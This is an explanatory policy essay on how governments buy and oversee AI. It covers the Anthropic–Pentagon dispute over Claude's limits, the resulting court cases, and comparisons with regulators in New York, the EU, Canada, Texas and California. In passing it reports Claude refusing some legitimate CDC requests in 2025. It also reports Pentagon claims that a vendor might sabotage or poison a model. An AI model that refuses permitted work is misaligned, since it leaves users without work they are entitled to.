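US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed the two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million. Tillipman identifies this as an other transaction agreement. Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military targeting and intelligence platform.

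Anthropic gave military users wider permissions than its commercial customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or stop a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Two months later GSA proposed a similar licence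 for civilian agencies but later dropped it.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, and a model could then assemble millions of them into personal profiles that no team of analysts would have had time to compile. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

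Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the country needs, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to national security and essential.

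Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, the ban would have covered a caterer at an army base that used Claude for its accounts.

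The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo describing Anthropic as a hostile vendor that could disable or alter Claude during fighting. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to instead

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Tillipman, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point and tied the sensitive uses to existing surveillance law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today", but it has not published the full text or identified the type of agreement.

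Three days later, after a user boycott and an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees supporting Anthropic's position, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new wording that bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement.

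Tillipman questions how much the ban still prohibits, given that it includes the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages, and the summary includes a detailed profile of his cousin in Ohio. The analyst did not set out to monitor the cousin, so the Pentagon could argue that it had complied. OpenAI could disagree and file a claim, if the agreement provides for one, but it might wait months or years for an answer.

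Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could hold the Pentagon to, while OpenAI accepted limits whose meaning depends on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets first. Tillipman sees this authority to interpret as the main difference between two otherwise similar positions.

OpenAI may still have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls the safety software around them, and that its cleared staff are involved. Anthropic handed over a fixed model that it could no longer access or shut down. If the Pentagon's main worry was vendor interference, OpenAI's arrangement looks riskier. But nobody outside knows what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would expect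 OpenAI to remove the block.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation on March 26, while the first case continued. The designation under the 2018 law was not before her and stayed in force. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. By then the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. She found no evidence for this, and the Pentagon tests each new model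 before deploying it.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, which she took to mean covert acts and not open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why less drastic measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

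The D.C. Circuit took a different view and on April 8 refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

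The laws' wording may explain part of the split. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product, so the Pentagon had an easier case. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the free speech and due process claims that Lin had accepted.

| Measure | Ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
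| Trump's order to all agencies | Unlawful retaliation (California) | Agencies may buy Claude |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | No legal authority, as the government conceded (California) | Contractors may use Claude in their other work |
| Designation under section 3252 | Unlawful (California) | Not in force |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Lawful, 2–1 (D.C. Circuit) | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

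On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. That prediction is uncertain, because three successes are weak evidence of how often the court denies such requests.

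The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do on them. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a company with a large defence business, stopping may be simpler than proving that no employee used Claude on a Pentagon project.

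#### How Claude returned to civilian agencies

GSA had removed Anthropic's models from its USAi platform on the day of Trump's order, announcing that it "stands with the President". Lin's March injunction restored the arrangements in place before that day, including the $1 offer that Anthropic had made through GSA in 2025. The injunction left agencies free to stop buying from Anthropic and choose other suppliers by lawful means.

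By April the administration was interested in Anthropic again. The company had briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cites news reports from around that time that OMB was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos and that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it. Anthropic extended the $1 offer until the end of October, and on October 27 GSA replaced it with the 40% discount. FedScoop judged that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid.

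The Department of Health and Human Services reversed its position most sharply. On March 2 it told employees to "identify potential alternatives" to Claude, but in October it argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

GSA can sell a product that the Pentagon excludes without contradiction, since a fault in a benefits chatbot is less dangerous than a fault in a targeting system. But that reasoning doesn't support the original order, which covered every agency regardless of how it used Claude.

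### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses military technology but can't remove a company's chief executive. If every vendor kept its own list of forbidden uses, a commander using five companies' models would have to follow five sets of rules in addition to the law. Commanders also couldn't plan an operation if they had to ask a vendor for exceptions while it was under way. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

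Vendors' restrictions can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. A customer that can't tell how a product works has good reason to want a supplier it trusts.

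Anthropic's best argument is that a company may choose what it sells. It asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance, but did not ask it to give them up. Anthropic had tested the model and thought it would fail at these tasks, so it refused to allow them, much as a crane maker might refuse to certify a crane for a load it can't safely lift. Its limits had applied for two years without complaint, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors.

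The two arguments are compatible until the vendor refuses. The government decides what is lawful and picks its suppliers, the vendor decides whether to sell, and if they can't agree they part ways. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do this. The dispute is about what the government may do to a vendor that refuses.

The Pentagon argued that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would not have been enough, because Claude could still have reached Pentagon systems inside other companies' products. This is its strongest reason for a formal exclusion, though Michael's memo did not include it. Lin answered that the ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. Those rules would have required the Pentagon to tell Anthropic its reasons and hear its reply before making a final decision. Michael's misunderstanding about whether Anthropic could switch Claude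 off would probably have come out then instead of in court.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for excluding Anthropic from its own systems, but it used a poor procedure. It had almost no case for the wider measures, which did most of the damage. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the July 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. A threat to a developer's dealings with every defence contractor is much harder to resist than the loss of one contract, and other vendors will remember this when they negotiate. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

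### The buyer as rule-maker, interpreter and enforcer

Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress did not debate the "any lawful use" rule, and the public had no chance to comment on it. Hegseth set the rule in a memo, and his department would have decided in each case which uses were lawful. When a vendor refused, he imposed the penalty. Michael led the negotiations for the Pentagon and then wrote the assessment that declared the company he had negotiated with a security risk.

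Surveillance law and the Constitution still apply to the Pentagon, whatever its contracts say. But the Pentagon usually interprets them first, and often no one else does before it acts. Congress had a small part in the penalty, because section 3252 requires the secretary to tell its committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent them six identical letters that did not discuss such measures, and the committees did not ask for more.

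This left the courts as the only outside check. Lin blocked all but one of the measures 27 days after Trump's order, far faster than a vendor could expect to win a contract claim. The ruling protected Anthropic's business and let civilian agencies keep a product they wanted. It did not settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to build profiles of Americans, because the judges had to decide only whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully. The people who might be profiled had no part in the cases, though advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union filed supporting briefs.

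Most of what the public knows about the terms came out because the two sides argued in the press. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons its "risk level" had risen. A vendor that wants to avoid the same label might reasonably conclude that it should raise objections privately or not at all.

### California's second opinion

In his March 30 order on AI purchasing, Governor Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology must issue guidance so state agencies can still buy easily from that company. The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes. A Bloomberg Government commentary called this the order's most consequential clause because one government could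 bring back a vendor another had excluded.

That overstates its legal effect. The Pentagon's designation governs the Pentagon's supply chain and never stopped a California benefits office from buying Claude. The guidance would mainly reassure state officials who might otherwise treat the federal label as a warning. It would not help a consultancy that works for both governments, which would still have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon projects. Newsom also signed the order four weeks after the Anthropic designation, so on a strict reading that designation might not count as "new". Whether it did became much less important in June, when the state announced its half-price deal with Anthropic.

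A state review could still be useful if it put technical evidence on the record. If the state's security officer had read Michael's memo in March, the officer could have asked how Anthropic would reach a model running on the Pentagon's own servers. But the officer works in the Department of Technology, which helps the state buy AI, and answers to a governor who opposes the president on AI policy. Newsom set no test for what makes a designation "improper" and did not require the officer to publish the reasons for a decision.

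## How buying offices compare with regulatory agencies

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wrote the rule on lawful use, interpreted it and punished Anthropic for refusing it. Governments could instead have such rules written and enforced by a regulatory agency, which does not buy or run the systems it judges. Regulators have stronger formal powers, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools suggests that they can leave them almost unused.

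### Six differences

| | Buying or IT office | Regulatory agency |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | The executive's control over its own agencies and spending, with some support from statute | A statute that defines the duty and names the enforcer |
| Who must comply | Agencies, and vendors that sign a contract | Every firm or person the statute covers, sometimes including government |
| Independence from the system's owner | Low, since both usually answer to the same agency head, president or governor | Higher, though elected leaders often choose its head and set its budget |
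| Sanctions | Refusing to buy, suspending the product, withholding payment, ending the contract | Subpoenas, fines, court orders |
| Redress for people harmed | Usually none under the contract or policy; other laws may help | A place to complain, and sometimes restitution |
| How a successor can undo the rule | With a new memo | With a new statute or rulemaking, though it can neglect enforcement without either |

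A buying office gets most of its power from being a customer, which limits what it can demand. Agencies mostly buy AI under FAR Part 12, the quick route for commercial products. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary *FAR from the APA* argues that Part 12 usually prevents agencies from demanding a model's training data or audit logs. A legislature could require every vendor to show these records to a regulator.

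The commentary's main example is SweetREX, an AI tool that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Staff had to explain in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must give lawful reasons when it changes a rule, and the commentary argues that an agency can't meet that duty with a model whose training it can't inspect. This goes a little too far, because officials can check a suggestion and supply their own reasons for adopting it. But they are unlikely to do that for so many sections when they have to write a justification only if they disagree.

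A regulator can be independent of a system's owner without being independent of politics. New York City's consumer agency doesn't own the hiring software it polices, but its commissioner serves the same mayor as the head of the city's IT office.

An employer that breaks the New York hiring law can owe up to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $135,000 for one violation left uncorrected for 90 days. A buying office can take away only its own business, although a small vendor with few other customers may fear that more than a fine.

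Neither buying offices nor regulatory agencies reliably compensate people harmed by automated systems. When Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, some of them sued the state under its constitution in 2015. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

New York's hiring law has outlasted two mayors, while each of OMB's 2025 memos replaced one from the previous administration. But a mayor can greatly strengthen or weaken the hiring law's effect by changing the enforcement staff, without changing its text.

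### Why Sanchez-Graells thinks buyers will fail

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argues in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail* that governments are asking public buyers to act as gatekeepers without equipping them for it. He was writing mainly about Britain in 2022 and early 2023, when its government relied on purchasing guidance instead of legislation to control public-sector AI.

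He reasons that regulating by contract requires clear obligations, a means of enforcement, and staff who can write, monitor and enforce those obligations. Under Britain's guidelines, buyers were supposed to fix flaws and bias in their data before going to market, and to carry out an impact assessment, but the guidelines offered little on how to do either. The advice was too vague for inexperienced buyers to follow and added nothing to what experienced ones knew.

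He expects enforcement to fail even if the obligations become clearer, and compares AI with outsourced public services. A council that hires a company to run a care home can count the meals served, but it will struggle to enforce a duty to treat residents kindly. A term requiring a fraud tool to be "fair" or "explainable" is similarly hard to enforce. The benefits agency could pay the vendor less, but the tool would still be unfair. It could end the contract, but a replacement may be slow and expensive to find. It could also hold the failure against the vendor in the next competition, but that would be too late for claimants who had already lost payments.

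This argument is persuasive for explainability and ethics but weaker for requirements an agency can measure. The benefits agency could require that the fraud tool flag no more than 10% of honest claimants, test it on 1,000 random claims, and refuse to pay if it failed. Consistent with this, GSA reduced its neutrality requirement to "reasonable efforts" but kept its 30-day window for comparing old and new models, whose length either side can check.

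Britain tried to make up for its shortage of skills by creating a list of suppliers from which public bodies could buy AI services and advice. The government first advertised the arrangement at £90 million, then raised its value to £200 million for a 42-month period. That sum would employ about 570 specialists at £100,000 a year for the period, although it was a ceiling that buyers may not have reached. Sanchez-Graells worries that consultants will end up choosing the rules in the contracts, that some of them also develop AI, and that they take what they learn with them when they leave.

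He proposes that Parliament legislate minimum requirements for data, impact assessments and transparency across the public sector. Public bodies would put these requirements in their contracts by referring to the law. A new independent body, the AI in the Public Sector Authority, would enforce the requirements. Until public bodies had enough skilled staff, they would need its approval for every project to develop, buy or deploy AI. Later it could exempt well-understood uses, and public bodies that had proved their competence. He would not give the job to Britain's data protection regulator, which lacks knowledge of procurement, or to the Cabinet Office, which lacks independence.

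Prior approval could create a long queue. US agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories. If each took a reviewer five working days, reviewing them all in a year would require about 80 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 445 uses that agencies had labelled high-impact would require about ten. But if agencies kept control of the label, they could avoid review by not applying it, so the authority would also have to decide which uses count as high-impact.

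### What buyers can do that regulators often can't

Sanchez-Graells was responding partly to submissions to a parliamentary inquiry that favoured using procurement. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, wanted officials to score bidders higher for commitment to ethical standards. The Oxford Internet Institute suggested a list of approved vendors that had agreed to transparency requirements. BILETA, an association of technology law academics, wanted buyers to demand enough access to test vendors' claims about accuracy and bias.

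A buyer can also act quickly. GSA had a binding AI clause seven and a half months after its first draft, while New York City began enforcing its hiring law about a year and a half after enacting it. The benefits agency can test a fraud tool on old claims before anyone loses a payment, whereas a regulator that relies on complaints hears about the tool only after people have been affected.

Most usefully, a buyer can refuse a product without proving that it has harmed anyone or broken a law. Rebecca, the city reviewer in the study by Johnson and colleagues, refused one because performance data was withheld. A regulator would have needed a law requiring disclosure.

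This freedom has limits. Federal buyers must judge bids by the criteria they published, and a losing bidder can protest, so the benefits agency needs to put its test in the solicitation. The agency also has far less leverage once it has signed the contract and its staff depend on the tool.

A legislature can also give a regulator the power to approve or reject products before they are used, as Congress did with the FDA and as Sanchez-Graells proposes for public-sector AI. Until it does, the buyer is often the only official who can reject a product in advance.

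### A regulator put to the test in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. Employers and employment agencies may use such tools in the city only with a bias audit and notices to the people affected, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department, which also handles consumer complaints, enforces the law.

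An independent auditor must examine each tool every year and compare its results by sex, race and ethnicity. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's selection rate, 30%, divided by the men's, 40%, gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of such figures, but the law sets no passing score, so the employer can keep using a tool with a poor ratio unless another law forbids it.

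The State Comptroller, New York's elected auditor, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results on December 2, 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the system "ineffective".

| What the auditors looked at | Result |
|---|---|
| Complaints about hiring tools that reached the department | 2 |
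| Test calls to 311, the city's helpline, that staff sent to the wrong place | 75% |
| Companies whose published bias audits the department had reviewed | 32 |
| Problems the department found | 1 |
| Potential problems the auditors found in the same set | At least 17 |

The count of two complaints comes from Hoodline (2026), a local news site reporting the auditors' findings. If real complaints got through at the same rate as the test calls, two complaints would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers, so lost calls can't explain most of the missing complaints. Many applicants probably never connected a rejection with software, or didn't know they could complain. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one test caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking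 the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

The 17 problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so this doesn't mean that half of the 32 companies broke the law.

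The sample also leaves out the employers most likely to be breaking the law. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published bias audits, so an employer that used a hiring tool and published nothing would not appear. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for it.

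The department had a formal Enforcement Workbook but didn't use it for these reviews. It also didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, whose staff could have helped it judge the audits. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult that office in future. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found.

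Some of the weakness is in the rules because, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, employers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the department's rules confine this to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Federal agencies make a similar judgement when they decide whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but OMB's wording is broader.

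Even among covered employers, audits vary in depth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law as a case study and notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

The department has become more active since the audit period. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division under Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission in the Biden administration. Under the city's general consumer protection law, he can issue subpoenas and go to court for injunctions and restitution. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, although it doesn't describe any new case under Local Law 144. Levine already had most of these powers when he started, so the change came from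 money, staff and the mayor's priorities, and a later mayor could reverse it as easily.

### The same auditor at the city's IT office

The State Comptroller has also examined New York City's own use of AI, which allows a rough comparison between a regulator and an IT office in the same city. A 2023 audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police, the schools and the child welfare service. It found that agencies had to report some AI uses each year but had no rules for using AI.

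A follow-up published on August 27, 2026, found that the IT office had "partially implemented" all three 2023 recommendations as of April, Smart Cities Dive reports. The office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for checking data quality, arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias, or definition of acceptable use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that risk assessments were optional for agencies and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

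The IT office made progress by publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, setting up a citywide steering committee, and recording more algorithmic tools than ever in its March 2026 report. But *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, by the city's separately elected comptroller, found that the office had spent $100 million on MyCity, a portal for public services, had managed it poorly, and wanted another $81 million. The audit also found that the portal's chatbot gave residents inaccurate and inconsistent answers. Any sensible accuracy rule would have caught this problem, and the same office was responsible for the city's AI rules.

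The two offices failed in different ways. The consumer agency had a legal duty to enforce, a penalty it could impose and a written procedure, so the auditors could measure how far it fell short. The IT office had few binding requirements of its own, so the auditors could mostly report that it hadn't written those requirements yet. In 2025, an applicant with a complaint could at least cite a law, while a resident misled by a city algorithm had no formal place to complain.

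The City Council tried to fix this in November 2025 by unanimously passing the GUARD Act. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) describes the act as at least the third attempt in six years to create a framework for the city's own algorithms. According to the New York City Council (2025), it provides for an independent office to audit agencies' AI and investigate public complaints, citywide standards for fairness testing, and a published list of the systems the office has assessed before deployment. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall has budgeted six posts for it, but by September had announced nothing further about its work.

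### Four other ways to divide the work

| Government | Writes the rules | Buys | Runs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | European Parliament and Council | Each institution, often through shared contracts | Each institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Canada | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | Departments and a central purchasing department | Departments | Departments and peer reviewers; the Treasury Board for the riskiest systems |
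| Texas | Legislature; the IT department sets standards for state agencies | Agencies, often through the IT department's contracts | Agencies | Attorney general for private firms; the IT department for its test programme |
| California, under its 2026 laws | Legislature; Government Operations Agency | General Services and other departments | Technology and other departments | Private assessors, whom the Government Operations Agency oversees |

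The European Union comes closest to what Sanchez-Graells wants. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI that EU institutions use. It already polices their handling of personal data and doesn't answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2025 it has been able to fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI and up to €750,000 for other violations. Private firms face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use. The lower cap for institutions makes sense because a fine on a public body mostly moves public money around, and the publicity may matter more than the fine.

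The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so the supervisor may not yet have much to enforce for these systems.

A case under the older data protection law better shows how such a supervisor behaves. In March 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 office software broke data protection rules, and it ordered the Commission to stop certain transfers of data outside Europe by December. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the supervisor closed the matter in July 2025. An outside body had made the Commission fix a product it had already bought, which no US inspector general could have ordered. But the process took more than four years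 from the start of the investigation in May 2021.

**Canada.** The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department answers a long questionnaire that places the system at one of four risk levels. It must publish the result, tell people that the decision is automated, explain the outcome and tell them how to challenge it. Riskier systems need a peer review, and those at the highest level need Treasury Board approval.

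Canada's arrangement is like OMB's in that the rule-writers sit at the centre of the executive and departments assess themselves. But Canadian departments determine risk levels with a scored questionnaire that anyone can read afterwards, so an official who wants to understate the risk has to answer a specific question falsely in public. In the United States, the official can write that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for a decision.

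Departments published only a few dozen assessments in the directive's first six years, but in November 2025 the government released a register of more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems summarise documents or translate text and don't help decide anyone's case, so the gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rule. Someone would have to go through the register to find out, and the directive doesn't give that job to an outsider.

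The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Act, the Department of Information Resources (DIR), which negotiates the state's IT contracts, also runs a "sandbox" where approved private firms can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences and rules that would otherwise apply. Participants report to DIR every quarter. The attorney general, a separately elected official, enforces the Act but can't punish participants for breaking rules that the programme has waived. The Act's core prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply to them.

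Texas has therefore given its buying office, DIR, the power to grant relief but not to punish. DIR has relevant skills, and a company in the sandbox may show it more than a bidder would. But the same company could be selling through a DIR contract and paying DIR a percentage of its sales. DIR would then have reason both to keep the vendor happy and to use what it had learned in the sandbox when negotiating. DIR could reduce these risks by assigning different staff to the sandbox and to contracts, and by publishing the names of firms that take part in both. The sandbox programme is less than a year old, too new to judge by results.

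California Governor Newsom signed both assessor laws on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under Senate Bill 813, the Government Operations Agency must take steps by January 1, 2028 to choose and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring the largest AI developers to pay for an outside audit every year.

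From January 1, 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the same agency. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows that lawmakers softened the rules on auditors' independence. An earlier text would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, and requires them to turn down work if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their judgement.

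The choice of agency is odd. Early versions of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks, would have had the attorney general choose the verification organisations. A later version would have created a separate AI Standards and Safety Commission. Lawmakers eventually gave the work to the agency that contains both the state's purchasing department and its technology department. It's unclear why, though a new commission costs money and an existing agency can start sooner.

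A conflict of interest would arise if the state hired a registered auditor to examine one of its own systems. An auditor who criticised a tool chosen by the technology department would depend on that department's parent agency for its registration. This hardly matters for audits of private developers, since the agency doesn't own their models. The attorney general could handle complaints against auditors of state systems, which would remove the problem without a new commission.

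### Separating jobs without a new agency

Creating an authority takes legislation and money, and New York's delayed office suggests it may also take longer than planned. But governments can move some of the most sensitive decisions from a system's owner to other officials they already have.

**Outside audit of risk labels.** An inspector general or state auditor could check a random sample of the uses an agency has labeled not high-risk. Suppose the benefits agency has given 190 uses that label and the auditor examines 30. If three are mislabeled, the best estimate is that about 19 of the 190 are, though the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 50. Even with an estimate that imprecise, a legislator could judge whether to trust the agency's labels.

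There is reasonable evidence that a second reviewer finds problems an agency has missed. New York's auditors found at least 17 potential problems where the consumer agency had found one. The Small Business Administration's inspector general questioned the label on a fraud pilot that the agency had left out of its inventory. The evidence that agencies then act is weaker, because neither auditor could compel them to, and New York's IT office had only partly carried out the auditors' 2023 recommendations three years later. A law could leave the decision with the agency but give it 60 days to either accept the auditor's label or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

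OMB already tells agencies to publish summaries of their waivers, but agencies have issued hardly any, so publishing the reason for every lowered label would be more useful. Published inventories let reporters catch Homeland Security's deletions in July 2026. New York's planned list of assessed systems should allow a similar check, since a tool in the city's inventory but not on the list probably wasn't assessed before deployment. It is less clear whether publication also leads officials to make better decisions, and Canada's experience suggests that officials may publish very little even when required to.

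The Yale commentary recommends that agencies buy AI that supports important decisions under FAR Part 15, a slower procedure in which officials negotiate the terms of each contract. The benefits agency could then negotiate for its fraud tool's training records and the factors behind each score, but a conventional contract can take two years. A sensible compromise would keep the quick route for office chatbots and reserve negotiation for tools that affect people's rights or income, as long as someone other than the program manager who wants the tool decides which route applies.

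New York's experience shows the risk of relying on a general helpline for appeals, because people may not find their way to it. An applicant had to suspect that software was involved, know that a law covered it, and reach a call-taker who knew where to send the complaint. The benefits agency could remove all three obstacles by telling the claimant, in the letter that stops a payment, that a computer score contributed to the decision and naming an office that can restore the money.

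The agency should also record the outcomes of appeals. If 100 claimants appeal in a month and staff restore 80 payments, the fraud tool's managers have reason to examine it. They shouldn't conclude that it is wrong 80% of the time, though, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If only two people in a thousand appeal, the agency should call some of the others before assuming they agreed with the decision.
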